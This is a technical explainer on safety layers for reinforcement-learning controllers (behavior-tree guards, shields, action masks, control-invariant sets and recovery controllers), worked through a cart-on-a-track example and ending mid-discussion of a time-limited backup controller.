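# Safety guards in behavior trees and runtime shields for reinforcement learning

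## Learned policies, behavior trees and three ways to enforce a safety limit

A safety layer is a component outside a learned controller that restricts or overrides the controller's actions to keep the machine within a fixed limit, such as a minimum distance between a drone and nearby buildings. Engineers add one because reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind many of these controllers, improves performance but does not guarantee that any particular bad event will never happen. Roboticists who organise a machine's tasks in a behavior tree, a structure from the computer game industry, can place a safety check and a recovery routine ahead of the learned controller. Researchers in formal methods, the part of computer science that proves properties of systems, compute a "shield" that rules out individual unsafe actions. An action mask is part of the learned controller's own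 selection step and removes forbidden actions before the controller picks one.

### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a controller (the learner) acts on an environment in discrete steps. The state describes the situation at a step, such as a vehicle's position and speed, and the action is the command the learner gives. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that scores the step. A policy maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses the standard formal model, a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return, R = Σ γᵗ rₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives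 later rewards less weight.

At first the learner does not know which actions earn reward. It has to explore, trying actions whose consequences it cannot yet predict, before it can exploit what it has found. A common method takes the action that currently looks best on most steps and a random one with some small probability ε. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that exploration is also the first source of danger, because a learner that is unsure of its environment will sometimes try harmful actions.

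### A cart near the end of a track

Take a cart on a track with cells 0 to 9. Cell 10 and everything beyond it is a fall. The state is a pair (p, v): the position p and the speed v, a whole number from 0 to 3. At each step the learner picks an action a, which is −1 (brake), 0 (coast) or +1 (accelerate). The speed changes first, and the cart then moves forward by the new speed:

v′ = min(3, max(0, v + a)), p′ = p + v′

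The task is to land on cell 8, which means ending a step there; rolling over it does not count. The safety limit still applies afterward, so a cart that lands on cell 8 and then falls has completed the task but broken the limit.

| Step | Safe run: action | Safe run: (p, v) | Fatal run: action | Fatal run: (p, v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | (0, 0) | | (0, 0) |
| 1 | +1 | (1, 1) | +1 | (1, 1) |
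| 2 | +1 | (3, 2) | +1 | (3, 2) |
| 3 | +1 | (6, 3) | 0 | (5, 2) |
| 4 | −1 | (8, 2) | +1 | (8, 3) |
| 5 | −1 | (9, 1) | −1 | (10, 2), fall |
| 6 | −1 | (9, 0) | | |

Both runs land on cell 8 at step 4, the earliest step possible, since three steps of full acceleration cover only six cells. Both therefore earn the same reward for landing there. In the fatal run, the cart brakes as hard as it can at step 5 and falls anyway. The error came a step earlier, when the learner accelerated at (5, 2), five cells short of the drop. A check that waits for cell 10 therefore comes too late to prevent the fall, and finding the latest moment at which a safety layer can still help requires a separate calculation.

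### Penalties for violations

The obvious remedy is to penalize falling. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the usual form of this penalty in its baselines, subtracting λ from the task reward whenever the next state lies outside the safe set, with λ = 1 in one case and λ = 1000 in the other. Which value an engineer needs depends on the problem, as the cart example shows.

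Suppose the first landing on cell 8 gives a reward of 10, a fall gives −λ and ends the run, and γ = 0.9. From the start cell, the safe run is better for any positive λ, because both runs reach cell 8 on the same step. From (5, 2), accelerating lands the cart on cell 8 at once, but it falls a step later, for a return of 10 − 0.9λ. Coasting to (7, 2) and then braking to (8, 1) lands the cart one step later and lets it stop, for a return of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Accelerating therefore has the higher return for every λ below about 1.11. With λ = 1, the optimal policy drives the cart off the track from (5, 2), because the return is 9.1 rather than 9. Tests that start only from cell 0 will not reveal this.

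Raising λ helps in theory. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) shows that, under mild assumptions, any sufficiently large penalty on failure makes the optimal policy safe. In one of its examples, the policy was safe everywhere only once the penalty reached 111, two orders of magnitude above the reward. For learners that earn a bonus for keeping their choices random, a common way to encourage exploration, *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) gets only approximate safety from a large penalty. Large penalties can also make the learning updates noisier and the policy overcautious, according to *CSPO* (2026). *FAITH* (2026) traces the conflict between reward and safety to combining them in one optimisation. When they push the policy in opposite directions, a gain in safety can undo progress on the task.

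All of this applies to the optimal policy, which a neural network only approximates after finite training. *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) notes that the approximation is not guaranteed to avoid violations, especially in states unlike those it was trained on. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) write that a hand-written reward may omit some detail, which the learner then exploits, and that a learner may learn to behave safely without doing its task.

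Exploration is the harder problem, because the learner gets the penalty only by falling. Suppose it picks a random action on one step in ten, evenly among the three. Even after it has learned that accelerating at (5, 2) is fatal, it will still do so on one visit in thirty. Those falls are harmless in a simulator. In a demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, a simulated delivery drone had to avoid buildings and a second drone, and received a negative reward for every violation. It still accumulated violations before it learned to avoid collisions, whereas a shielded drone had none. A penalty is a reasonable way to teach a preference, but if a limit must also hold during training, something between the learner and the machine has to enforce it.

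### Behavior trees

A behavior tree is a structure for switching between the tasks of a robot or a game character. *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Colledanchise and Ögren, 2017) traces the idea to game developers who wanted to build characters' behavior from reusable modules. Roboticists have since adopted behavior trees, and *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses them to coordinate a humanoid's actions.

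The root of the tree sends out a signal, the tick, at a fixed frequency. A node runs only when a tick reaches it, and it immediately returns Success, Failure or Running to its parent. The leaves are condition nodes, which check a proposition, and action nodes, which command the machine. The inner nodes route the tick, and two kinds of inner node are enough for a safety layer.

| Node | Returns Success | Returns Failure | Returns Running |
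|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | if the proposition is true | if it is false | never |
| Action | on completion | if it cannot complete | while under way |
| Sequence | if every child succeeds | at the first child that fails | at the first child still running |
| Fallback | at the first child that succeeds | if every child fails | at the first child still running |

Sequence and Fallback nodes tick their children from left to right and stop at the first child that determines the node's result, so children further to the left have higher priority.

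Each tick of a behavior tree starts at the root, whereas a state machine continues from the state it was in. The tree therefore rechecks the conditions on the left while an action on the right is still running. In an example by Colledanchise and Ögren, a robot is carrying a ball to a bin when someone takes the ball and puts it on the floor. On the next tick the condition "ball close" fails, so the tick no longer reaches the action "approach bin". The robot goes back for the ball, although the designer drew no link between those two actions.

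Software libraries name their nodes differently, which matters for a safety layer. In the convention of *Adaptive Manipulation using Behavior Trees* (2024), a plain Sequence returns to the child that was running and skips the earlier ones, and only a ReactiveSequence checks them again. A safety check built with the plain node passes once and then leaves the learner unsupervised for as long as it keeps running. *Execution Semantics of Behavior Trees in Robotic Applications* (2024) adds that when an earlier child returns Running or Failure, a reactive node halts any later child that is still active, which takes control away from a learner in mid-task. A guarded tree therefore needs reactive nodes throughout.

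### One tick through a guarded tree

The smallest tree that protects a learner is

Sequence(Fallback(safe?, recover), learner)

Sprague and Ögren (2018), in *Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees*, analyse a slightly larger behavior tree, with another branch that switches to a conventional controller when the learner takes too long. Their example for the first branch is an agent that moves away from the edge of a cliff. For the cart, "safe?" is a test on (p, v), and "recover" applies the brakes.

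If the test holds, the root Sequence ticks the Fallback, which ticks "safe?", which returns Success. The Fallback needs only one child to succeed, so it returns Success without ticking "recover". The Sequence then ticks the learner, which picks an action and returns Running, so the Sequence also returns Running.

If the test fails, the Fallback ticks "recover", which commands a = −1 and returns Running. The Fallback then returns Running too, so the Sequence stops before ticking the learner, and the learner's network computes no action on this step. The next tick starts from "safe?" again, and the learner resumes on the first tick when the test passes.

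The recovery action can also finish, and its designer has to consider both Success and Failure. If "recover" returns Success while "safe?" is still false, the Fallback succeeds and the Sequence runs the learner in the same tick. The recovery action must therefore return Success only when the learner can safely drive. If "recover" returns Failure, the whole tree fails, and *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2020) notes that the machine may then receive no command. If receiving no command is equivalent to a = 0, a cart at speed 2 keeps rolling towards the edge. *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems* (2022) mentions a remedy, an extra layer on top that runs when the main tree has returned Success or Failure.

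Sprague and Ögren write Sᵢ for the region of states in which subtree i returns Success and fᵢ for the update rule that gives the next state. A Sequence of two subtrees follows f₂ when the current state is in S₁ and f₁ otherwise, so in the guarded tree the learner drives the cart exactly when the first branch returns Success.

### Guard, shield and mask

A guard is that first branch, Fallback(safe?, recover). It takes only the state as input, because the learner has not run yet. When the condition fails, the guard keeps the learner from running for one or more ticks. At (5, 2), coasting and braking are both harmless and accelerating is fatal, but a guard cannot block only the acceleration. It can either let the learner drive and risk accelerating, or brake and rule out coasting too. A guard needs only a condition and a recovery controller, which an engineer can write by hand, and it works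 with any learner. Whether it keeps the cart on the track depends on how early the condition fails and how well the recovery works.

A shield identifies which actions are safe in a given state. Software computes it in advance from a safety specification and an abstract model of the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues proposed placing it either before or after the learner's choice. A preemptive shield restricts the learner to a list of allowed actions, which at (5, 2) are −1 and 0. A post-posed shield checks the action the learner has chosen, and at (5, 2) it allows −1 and 0 but replaces +1 with one of them. Either way, the learner can still choose any action that does not endanger the limit, which is far more freedom than a guard leaves it at (5, 2). Könighofer and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds relative to the model, so a shield computed for a cart with perfect brakes does not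 guarantee safety on a wet track.

An action mask works inside the learner's own choice. It too uses the state and the candidate actions, but it changes the probabilities from which the learner samples: forbidden actions drop to zero, and the rest scale up until they sum to one. Krasowski and colleagues write this as

π_m(a|s) = φ(s, a) π(a|s) / Σ π(a′|s), with the sum over all allowed actions a′,

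where π is the original policy and φ(s, a) is 1 for an action verified as safe and 0 otherwise. If the policy at (5, 2) gives braking, coasting and accelerating the probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the mask turns them into 0.4, 0.6 and 0. The list of forbidden actions can come from a preemptive shield or from a rule that someone wrote by hand, and the mask is only as trustworthy as that list. It also requires a learning algorithm that accepts one. Several popular algorithms have such versions, while a post-posed shield can sit behind a finished policy that nobody intends to touch again.

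Engineers compare these mechanisms by counting violations and interventions. A violation is a step on which the safety limit is broken, here by a fall. An intervention is a step on which the safety layer changes what the learner would have done, which may well prevent a violation. Interventions are easy to count for a post-posed shield because the log holds both the proposed action and the executed one. Under a mask, the learner never proposes a forbidden action, so the log doesn't show interventions, and an engineer has to calculate their frequency from the unmasked probabilities. At (5, 2), these probabilities give an intervention on half of all visits.

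## Working out when the safety layer must take over

By the time the cart reached (8, 3) in the fatal run, even full braking could not save it. A safety layer must take over while some action can still save the cart, and an engineer can calculate that moment from the cart's equations of motion.

### Admissible states and control-invariant sets

A state is admissible if it does not itself break the safety limit. The cart has 40 admissible states, ten cells times four speeds. Speed doesn't affect admissibility, so (9, 3) is as admissible as (9, 0). *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so its state is admissible, but it can't stop in time. Runtime assurance is the control engineer's name for checking a controller's commands while it runs and replacing the unsafe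 ones.

A set of admissible states is control-invariant if, from every state in the set, some action leads to a state in the set. A controller that always picks such an action never leaves the set and so never breaks the limit. The ten states in which the cart stands still form a control-invariant set, because braking at speed 0 leaves the state unchanged. A safety layer that confined the cart to those states would be safe but would never let it move. The engineer therefore wants the largest control-invariant set, which Hobbs and colleagues call the viability kernel. Alshiekh and colleagues obtain the same kind of set for their shields by solving a game against the environment, and call it the winning region.

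The admissible states and the largest control-invariant set differ only because the brakes have limits. If the cart could stop from any speed in one step, all 40 admissible states would form a control-invariant set. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), a paper on safety filters on an F-16 jet, notes that control-invariant sets can be constructed systematically when commands have no bounds, but that bounds make this quite difficult.

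### The backward computation

The definition is circular, since a state belongs to the set only if one of its successors does. The way around this is to begin with too many states and delete the ones that fail:

1. Start with C₀, the set of all admissible states.
2. For each state s in the current set Cₖ, work out the next state f(s, a) for every action a.
3. Delete s if all of those next states lie outside Cₖ. The states that remain form Cₖ₊₁.
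4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round deletes nothing.

In symbols, Cₖ₊₁ = {s ∈ Cₖ : f(s, a) ∈ Cₖ for some action a}.

For the cart, checking braking is enough. If braking takes the cart out of the set, coasting and accelerating do too, because they never leave it slower or further from the edge than braking does.

| Round | State | Next state under braking | Reason for deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
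| 1 | (8, 3) | (10, 2) | fall |
| 1 | (9, 3) | (11, 2) | fall |
| 1 | (9, 2) | (10, 1) | fall |
| 2 | (7, 3) | (9, 2) | no longer in the set |
| 3 | none | | |

The computation ends with 36 states. Each of them has an action that stays among the 36, since otherwise the third round would have deleted it. No larger control-invariant set exists, because the states deleted in round 1 lead off the track whatever the learner does, and (7, 3) leads either off the track or to one of those states. The round in which a state was deleted also shows how long the cart can avoid falling. From (8, 3) it falls on the next step, and from (7, 3) it can delay the fall by one step.

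A short formula describes the result. A cart that brakes from speed v rolls (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 0 = v(v − 1)/2 more cells before it stops, so it can still be on the track at the end exactly when

p + v(v − 1)/2 ≤ 9.

Hobbs and colleagues derive the equivalent for a car that moves continuously and can brake at up to 1 unit of acceleration. At distance d from the wall, its highest safe speed is √(2d), so it needs v²/2 of free road to stop from speed v. The cart needs slightly less because its speed drops before it moves.

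To add a safety margin, an engineer should build it into the admissible states and rerun the computation. For example, if cell 9 must stay free, removing its states from the existing set of 36 would leave (8, 2), even though braking from there takes the cart to (9, 1). Recomputing with cells 0 to 8 gives p + v(v − 1)/2 ≤ 8, a control-invariant set of 32 states.

### Why an admissible next state is not enough

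Stopping after the first round, which requires only that some action lead to an admissible state, can keep states from which the cart cannot avoid a fall. The definition of the control-invariant set printed in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) has only this requirement. On the cart it keeps 37 states, including (7, 3), because braking there leads to (9, 2), which is still on the track. Every action at (9, 2) then leads to a fall. A safety layer using this definition would let the cart enter (7, 3), find an acceptable action there, and find none on the next step.

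The correct condition is that the next state must lie in the same control-invariant set, not just be admissible. The error seems limited to that one definition, since elsewhere Hamilton and colleagues define the set by simulating a recovery and requiring every state along the way to be admissible. That rules out (7, 3) once the simulation covers two steps. But the weaker condition is easy to write by accident, because any check that looks only one step ahead for a violation is equivalent to it.

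### The condition for a guard

The 36 states are those from which the right action can still prevent a fall. Whether the learner may drive is a stricter question, because the learner may not pick the right action. A guard checks the state before the learner has chosen anything, so it has to allow for the worst choice. If C is the control-invariant set, the learner may drive in state s only if

f(s, a) ∈ C for every action a.

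The only change from the definition of a control-invariant set is that "some action" has become "every action".

The cart's worst action is always to accelerate, which brings its speed to w = min(3, v + 1). The cart moves w cells in that step and then needs another w(w − 1)/2 cells to stop, a total of w(w + 1)/2. The "safe?" test in the guarded tree is therefore p + w(w + 1)/2 ≤ 9.

| Speed v | Highest admissible cell | Highest cell from which the cart can stop | Highest cell where the learner may drive |
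|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Number of states | 40 | 36 | 24 |

If the guard uses this test and brakes as its recovery action, a cart that starts in one of the 36 states never falls, whatever actions the learner chooses. The learner may drive in 24 of these states, and every action it can take there leads to one of the 36. In the other 12, the guard brakes, which also keeps the cart within the 36.

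At (5, 2), where accelerating was the fatal mistake, the guard now brakes to (6, 1). The learner resumes there and can accelerate to (8, 2), so it lands on cell 8 only one step later than it did in the fatal run. The safe run is unchanged because the guard first acts at (6, 3), where the learner brakes anyway.

In six of the guard's 12 states, braking is the only safe action, so any safety layer would have to enforce it. In the other six, coasting is also safe, and a shield would allow it. At (9, 0), which is one of these six, coasting has the same effect as braking.

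How far ahead the test must look also depends on how often it runs. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), a framework for programming robots with a switch of this kind, lets the untrusted controller keep driving only if nothing it could do within the next two checking periods would take the robot out of the safe set. The test looks two periods ahead so that the safe controller runs at least once before the robot can leave the set. The proof uses nothing about the untrusted controller except the range of commands it can give, so an engineer can retrain or replace that controller without redoing the analysis.

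The cart's guard needs to look only one step ahead because it checks the state and issues its command in the same tick. If it ran only on every second step, the learner could accelerate twice between checks. The learner could then be left in control only in cells 0 to 5 at speed 0, cells 0 and 1 at speed 1, and cell 0 at higher speeds. That is 10 states instead of 24, even though the brakes are as good as before.

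### Two faults of a position-only condition

A simpler guard that looks only at the position and brakes once the cart has passed a certain cell would not work on this track, whichever cell the engineer chose.

Suppose the learner may drive on cells 0 to 4. It can then accelerate, coast and accelerate twice more, which produces the run

(0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1), (4, 2), (7, 3).

At (4, 2), the guard reads cell 4 and does nothing. It brakes one step later, at (7, 3), but that state is already outside the control-invariant set, so the cart rolls through (9, 2) and falls. Moving the threshold closer to the edge would allow the same run.

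Moving the limit back to cell 3 makes the guard safe, since even at full speed a cart on cell 3 gets no further than (6, 3), from which it can stop. However, slow carts now get stuck. A cart that moves from (3, 0) to (4, 1) triggers the guard, brakes to (4, 0), and stays there, because the condition fails on cell 4 at any speed and the recovery action only brakes. The only way to land on cell 8 from the start cell is to accelerate on three consecutive steps and then let the guard brake. The condition that includes speed avoids this problem because it lets a stationary cart drive on from any cell up to 8.

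A condition that checks position but not speed can work where there is more room to stop. Sprague and Ögren use one for a cart that balances a pole and can move both ways. The other controllers may drive while the cart is within a distance d_safe of the centre. This zone is 2·d_safe wide, so a cart that accelerates fully all the way across it needs another 2·d_safe to stop if it can brake as hard as it accelerates. They therefore require the obstacle to lie at least 2·d_safe beyond the strip where the emergency controller takes over. The strip must also be wider than the largest step the learner can take, so that the cart can't jump across it between two ticks. To prevent the cart from getting stuck, the emergency controller drives it back to the centre before handing over control.

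### Explicit sets

The formula for the cart, or a table of its 36 states, describes the set explicitly. The engineer works it out in advance, and the safety layer only checks whether the current state is in the set. For the cart, the first round of deletion checks 120 combinations of state and action, which a computer does instantly. The number of combinations grows steeply with the number of state variables. A machine with six variables, each divided into 100 values, has 100⁶ (a trillion) states, and every round has to go through all those that remain.

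Hobbs and colleagues describe other methods that avoid the table. One uses a Lyapunov function, a number computed from the state that keeps falling while a given controller settles the system. If the number never rises under that controller, the system cannot leave the region where the number is below a fixed value. This region is safe to use but may be much smaller than the largest control-invariant set, and the safety layer then keeps the learner out of states from which it could still have kept the system safe. Hobbs and colleagues consider explicit descriptions of safe regions usually conservative in this way, and expect the calculation to become intractable for complex systems with many variables.

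### Implicit sets and backup controllers

The alternative is to test one state at a time by simulating a backup controller, which in a guard is the recovery action. *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2024) accepts a state if the simulated run stays within the constraints and ends in a backup set, a smaller set that the backup controller is known to keep the system in. The accepted states form an implicit set, which nobody has to write down.

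For the cart, the backup controller brakes, and the backup set consists of the ten states at speed 0. From (6, 3), the simulation goes through (8, 2) and (9, 1) to (9, 0), so the state passes. From (7, 3), it goes through (9, 2) and then off the track, so the state fails. The requirement that the simulation end in the backup set matters when the simulation is short. After one step from (7, 3), the cart is still on the track but has not stopped, so only this requirement rules the state out.

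For machines that have no safe way to stop, Hobbs and colleagues suggest backup sets made of motions that can repeat forever, such as a circle for a fixed-wing aircraft or a safe orbit for a spacecraft.

The size of an implicit set depends on how good its backup controller is. For the cart, full braking is the best possible backup, so the simulation accepts the same 36 states as the backward computation. If the brakes responded one step late, the cart would first roll v extra cells, and only the 30 states with p + v(v + 1)/2 ≤ 9 would pass.

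The computation moves from the design stage to every check. A filter that receives the learner's command can apply it to its model and simulate the recovery from the resulting state. A guard does not have the command, so it must account for every command the learner could give. On the cart, this still takes one simulation, of an acceleration followed by at most three steps of braking, because the worst action is obvious. A machine with many motors may have no single worst command, in which case the guard needs a bound on all the states the learner could reach.

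Hamilton and colleagues find explicit checks generally more efficient and implicit ones easier to set up, since nobody has to define the set precisely. According to Hobbs and colleagues, implicit checks, which simulate the recovery, also adapt more readily when the surroundings change, because the engineer updates the model instead of recomputing a set. But the predictions get less accurate as the simulated recovery gets longer. A larger backup set shortens the simulation, so the engineer can shift work between computing the set and simulating the recovery.

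The simulation can also miss unsafe states between checks. *SafeSpace* (2026) points out that checking only at sampling times relaxes the original condition. For example, if cell 5 of the cart's track has a hole, a cart that accelerates from (3, 2) to (6, 3) rolls across it, but checking only the cells where steps end does not detect this. Shorter time steps or an extra margin around the hole reduce the risk.

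The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on F-16 jets is an implicit safety layer in regular use. Hobbs and colleagues describe how it projects a fixed recovery, a roll to wings level and a 5g pull-up, against stored terrain data and takes over when the projected path, with a buffer, meets the ground. In May 2016 it recovered a jet whose student pilot had passed out. Its designers also had to keep it from taking over too early, because pilots might switch it off if it interrupted them needlessly. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Those flights led to the criterion that a recovery is not a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

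Simulations run in advance can also replace those at run time, at some risk. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, did this for a delivery robot with a learned controller that had to stay within 1 m of its path. They simulated the backup controller from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths each, and found a region from which it always recovered without straying more than 0.681 m from the path. The robot can move 0.05 m in one control period, so they tightened the limit to 0.631 m to allow for the learner's worst step, as the cart's guard does. They could then check the current state without predicting the next one.

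In the later tests, a deliberately undertrained learner strayed up to 2.753 m from a square track without the safety layer. With it, the largest deviation was 0.936 m, within the 1 m limit but well above the 0.681 m that Jäger and colleagues had expected from simulations. Even the fully trained learner deviated by up to 0.708 m with the safety layer. They attributed the excess to the track's sharp turns, which the random paths had not covered. The estimated region was therefore inaccurate, and the robot stayed within its limit only because the limit left room for the error.

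## Building a guard subtree

Once the engineer knows in which states the learner may control the machine, they still have to choose where to put the guard in the tree, what recovery action it runs and when it gives control back. A mistake in any of these can make a correct safety condition ineffective or keep the machine from ever finishing its task.

### Placing the guard

In a Sequence, the guard must be to the left of the learner. In the reverse order, Sequence(learner, guard), each tick stops at the learner while it returns Running, so the guard never runs while the learner is in control. Colledanchise and Ögren give the example of a drone with "guarantee altitude above 1000 ft" on the left and its mission on the right. A designer can replace the mission branch without changing the altitude branch.

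A guard protects only the branches to its right under the same parent. If a robot has one learner for driving to a shelf and another for reaching into it, a guard inside the driving branch does nothing while the arm moves. A guard for a limit that applies to the whole robot therefore belongs directly under the root.

Designers can also write the check as a Fallback, in the form

Fallback(Sequence(unsafe?, recover), learner)

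While the recovery is running, this tree behaves like the guarded Sequence. But if the recovery returns Failure, the Fallback ticks its next child, which gives the learner control. In the Sequence form, a failed recovery makes the whole tree fail, and a layer above it can still command a stop. The Sequence is the better choice for a safety limit unless the recovery cannot fail.

### Nodes that remember finished children

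Even a correctly placed guard stops working if its parent skips finished children, as the plain Sequence described earlier does. Colledanchise and Ögren call such parents "nodes with memory". Such a node clears its memory only when it returns Success or Failure itself, which may never happen while the learner drives continuously.

Suppose the cart's learner always accelerates. Under a Sequence with memory, the cart runs through

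(0, 0), (1, 1), (3, 2), (6, 3), (9, 3)

and falls on the fifth step. A Sequence without memory rechecks the condition at (6, 3) and brakes, and the cart stops at (9, 0). In Colledanchise and Ögren's diagrams, the two trees differ by a single asterisk.

They recommend memory only where no unexpected event can undo a finished step, as on a production line where an arm picks, moves and places objects and nothing else disturbs them. A safety condition never meets this requirement, because the learner's own actions can make it false on any tick.

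### Choosing a recovery

The simplest recovery is to stop. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues simulated a small rover that has a top speed of 0.8 m/s and brakes at 1.6 m/s². The rover needs v²/(2 × 1.6) metres to stop from speed v, or 0.2 m from top speed. They add 0.2 m of clearance and 0.01 m for obstacles that protrude between two sensors to this distance, so the nearest obstacle must be at least 0.41 m away at top speed and 0.21 m away at rest.

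Some systems have no equivalent of brakes. Phan and colleagues also studied an artificial pancreas, which doses insulin for people with diabetes. Its strongest safety action is to switch off the pump, but that does not remove insulin the patient has already received, so the safety layer must reject an excessive dose before the pump delivers it.

Stopping also interrupts the task. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, measured this effect on a simulated robot arm. A pretrained neural network turned camera images and a written instruction into motion commands for three tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. They injected six faults, including rotated commands and a constant push on the hand, and ran each fault 30 times. They counted a run as unsafe if the arm left a box-shaped workspace.

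Cao and colleagues used a statistical monitor as their safety layer, not a behavior tree. It tracked a learned danger score. Once there was enough evidence that the score was rising when it should not, the robot set its motion command to zero and locked its joints. They tried three alarm settings on the same 180 faulty runs.

| Setting | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No stop | 83 (46.11%) | 12 (6.67%) |
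| Stop, early alarm | 19 (10.56%) | 10 (5.56%) |
| Stop, standard alarm | 40 (22.22%) | 10 (5.56%) |
| Stop, late alarm | 65 (36.11%) | 12 (6.67%) |

The faulty arm completed only 12 tasks without the stop, and two fewer with it. All 12 were under the mildest fault, a push of 10 newtons. None of the 30 runs with this fault left the workspace, yet the early alarm stopped 15 of them. Over all six faults it stopped 137 runs, at least 54 of which would have stayed inside the workspace anyway. In another 30 runs without any fault, the monitor never raised an alarm and the arm completed 26 tasks.

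The stop did not help the arm complete its tasks. When Cao and colleagues instead used a few recorded runs to correct the network's commands for each fault, the arm completed 101 of the 180 tasks and left the workspace once.

A retreat lets the machine continue. Phan and colleagues' rover brakes to a standstill, picks a random safe heading, turns and drives away from the obstacle. Since driving away can also be dangerous, the recovery routine checks the rover's motion at every step and restarts from braking if necessary.

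An engineer can combine a retreat and a stop in one guard, Fallback(safe?, retreat, stop), which stops only if the retreat fails. Colledanchise and Ögren build the same structure for a burglar in a computer game, who tries to escape from the police and fights if that fails. Because the tree rechecks the children on the left, the burglar stops fighting as soon as escape becomes possible.

### How wide the margin must be

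The guard must act before the learner can carry the machine past the states from which the recovery works. Sprague and Ögren turn this into a condition on the learner's largest step. Let O be the obstacle region, which the machine must never enter, and S the region in which the guard returns Success and lets the learner run. Let I be a set of states in which the guard is still running its recovery. The guard is *safeguarding* for a step length d if it meets three conditions:

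1. From every state in I, the recovery keeps the machine out of O.
2. From every state in I, the recovery brings the machine into S within a bounded time.
3. I surrounds S to a depth of d. In symbols, {x ∈ X : x ∉ S and inf_{s∈S} ‖x − s‖ ≤ d} ⊂ I, where X is the set of reachable states.

Their printed formula omits "x ∉ S", but the definition needs it, because I contains no states in which the guard has already succeeded.

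Lemma 2 then covers any learner with update rule f₂. If the guard is safeguarding for d and

max_x ‖x − f₂(x)‖ < d,

then Sequence(guard, learner) never enters O from a start in I. In words, any learner is safe behind the guard if its movement per tick is smaller than the guard's margin.

Colledanchise and Ögren prove this by tracing the machine's state. If the machine starts in I, the recovery keeps it out of O until it reaches S, where the learner takes over. If the learner then takes the machine out of S, its first state outside S is less than d away from S and so lies in I, where the recovery can again keep it out of O until it returns to S.

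The proof does not use the second condition, so a guard can be safe without meeting it. The cart's guard, for example, brakes forever at (9, 0) and never returns the cart to a state where the learner may drive.

A single step length makes the lemma easy to apply, but it can shrink the learner's region more than necessary. At (0, 1), accelerating moves the cart two cells and raises its speed by one. Since d must exceed the learner's largest step anywhere, the margin must also cover the same step from (8, 0), which would end in a fall at (10, 1). A stationary cart can move only one cell, so no action at (8, 0) does this. The lemma still excludes (8, 0) from the learner's region unless the engineer proves separately that the cart cannot reach (10, 1). It excludes (7, 0) and (6, 1) for the same reason, which leaves 21 of the 24 states that the state-by-state test allowed.

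### When control returns

A guard that returns control as soon as its condition holds may have to take it back on the next tick. Colledanchise and Ögren describe a robot that recharges when its battery falls to 20 percent. The robot charges to just over 20 percent, resumes its task, drops back to 20 percent and recharges again. Engineers call this rapid switching "chattering."

The cart does it too. If it starts at (6, 0) with a learner that always accelerates, the run is

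(6, 0), (7, 1), (7, 0), (8, 1), (8, 0), (9, 1), (9, 0).

Control switches between the learner and the guard at every step, and each time the guard takes over, it brakes and removes the speed the learner has just gained.

Chattering occurs where both controllers push the machine towards the boundary between their regions. Colledanchise and Ögren show that, with short enough ticks, chattering doesn't occur at a point on the boundary if at least one controller moves the machine away from the boundary into its own region. The recovery controller is meant to move the machine across the boundary, so avoiding chattering usually depends on the learner turning away from danger once it has control.

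The usual remedy is hysteresis, in which the guard takes control at one threshold and returns it at a stricter one. For the robot, Colledanchise and Ögren change the condition so charging starts at 20 percent and continues to 100 percent.

The recovery must be able to reach the stricter threshold, however. Suppose the cart's guard returns control only when the cart is stationary on cell 6 or lower. From (6, 0), the learner accelerates to (7, 1), the guard brakes to (7, 0), and the cart stays there, one cell short of its goal. Braking cannot move the cart backwards, so the rule that ended the chattering causes a deadlock. The engineer would have to use a recovery that can reverse the cart or choose a less strict threshold.

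Hysteresis also needs a stored value, because the current state does not show whether the machine is moving toward danger or away from it. Sprague and Ögren store a flag that makes the safety condition fail until the recovery has finished. A Fallback with memory inside the guard has the same effect. Once "safe?" fails, the Fallback keeps ticking "recover", without rechecking "safe?", until "recover" returns Success. The Sequence above the Fallback must still have no memory.

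Phan and colleagues tried two rules for returning control to the learner. For the artificial pancreas, they simulated the learner ten steps ahead and returned control only if it would not trigger the safety layer again in that time. For the rover, they required a distance of 0.81 m to the nearest obstacle, about twice the 0.41 m the rover needs at top speed. They found that the exact number of steps or distance made little difference. Neither rule weakens safety, because the check that takes control away from the learner keeps running.

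Waiting for a stricter threshold takes time. The learner kept training during 10,000 rover runs, and the recovery took over in 456 of them. It was in control for 70,974 steps in total, an average of 156 steps, or 15.6 seconds, in each of those 456 runs.

### A time limit and a backup controller

Even with a good rule for returning control, the learner may wander around safely and never complete its task. Sprague and Ögren therefore add a time limit and a conventional controller that is known to reach the goal:

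Sequence(Fallback(safe?, recover), Fallback(time left?, backup), learner)

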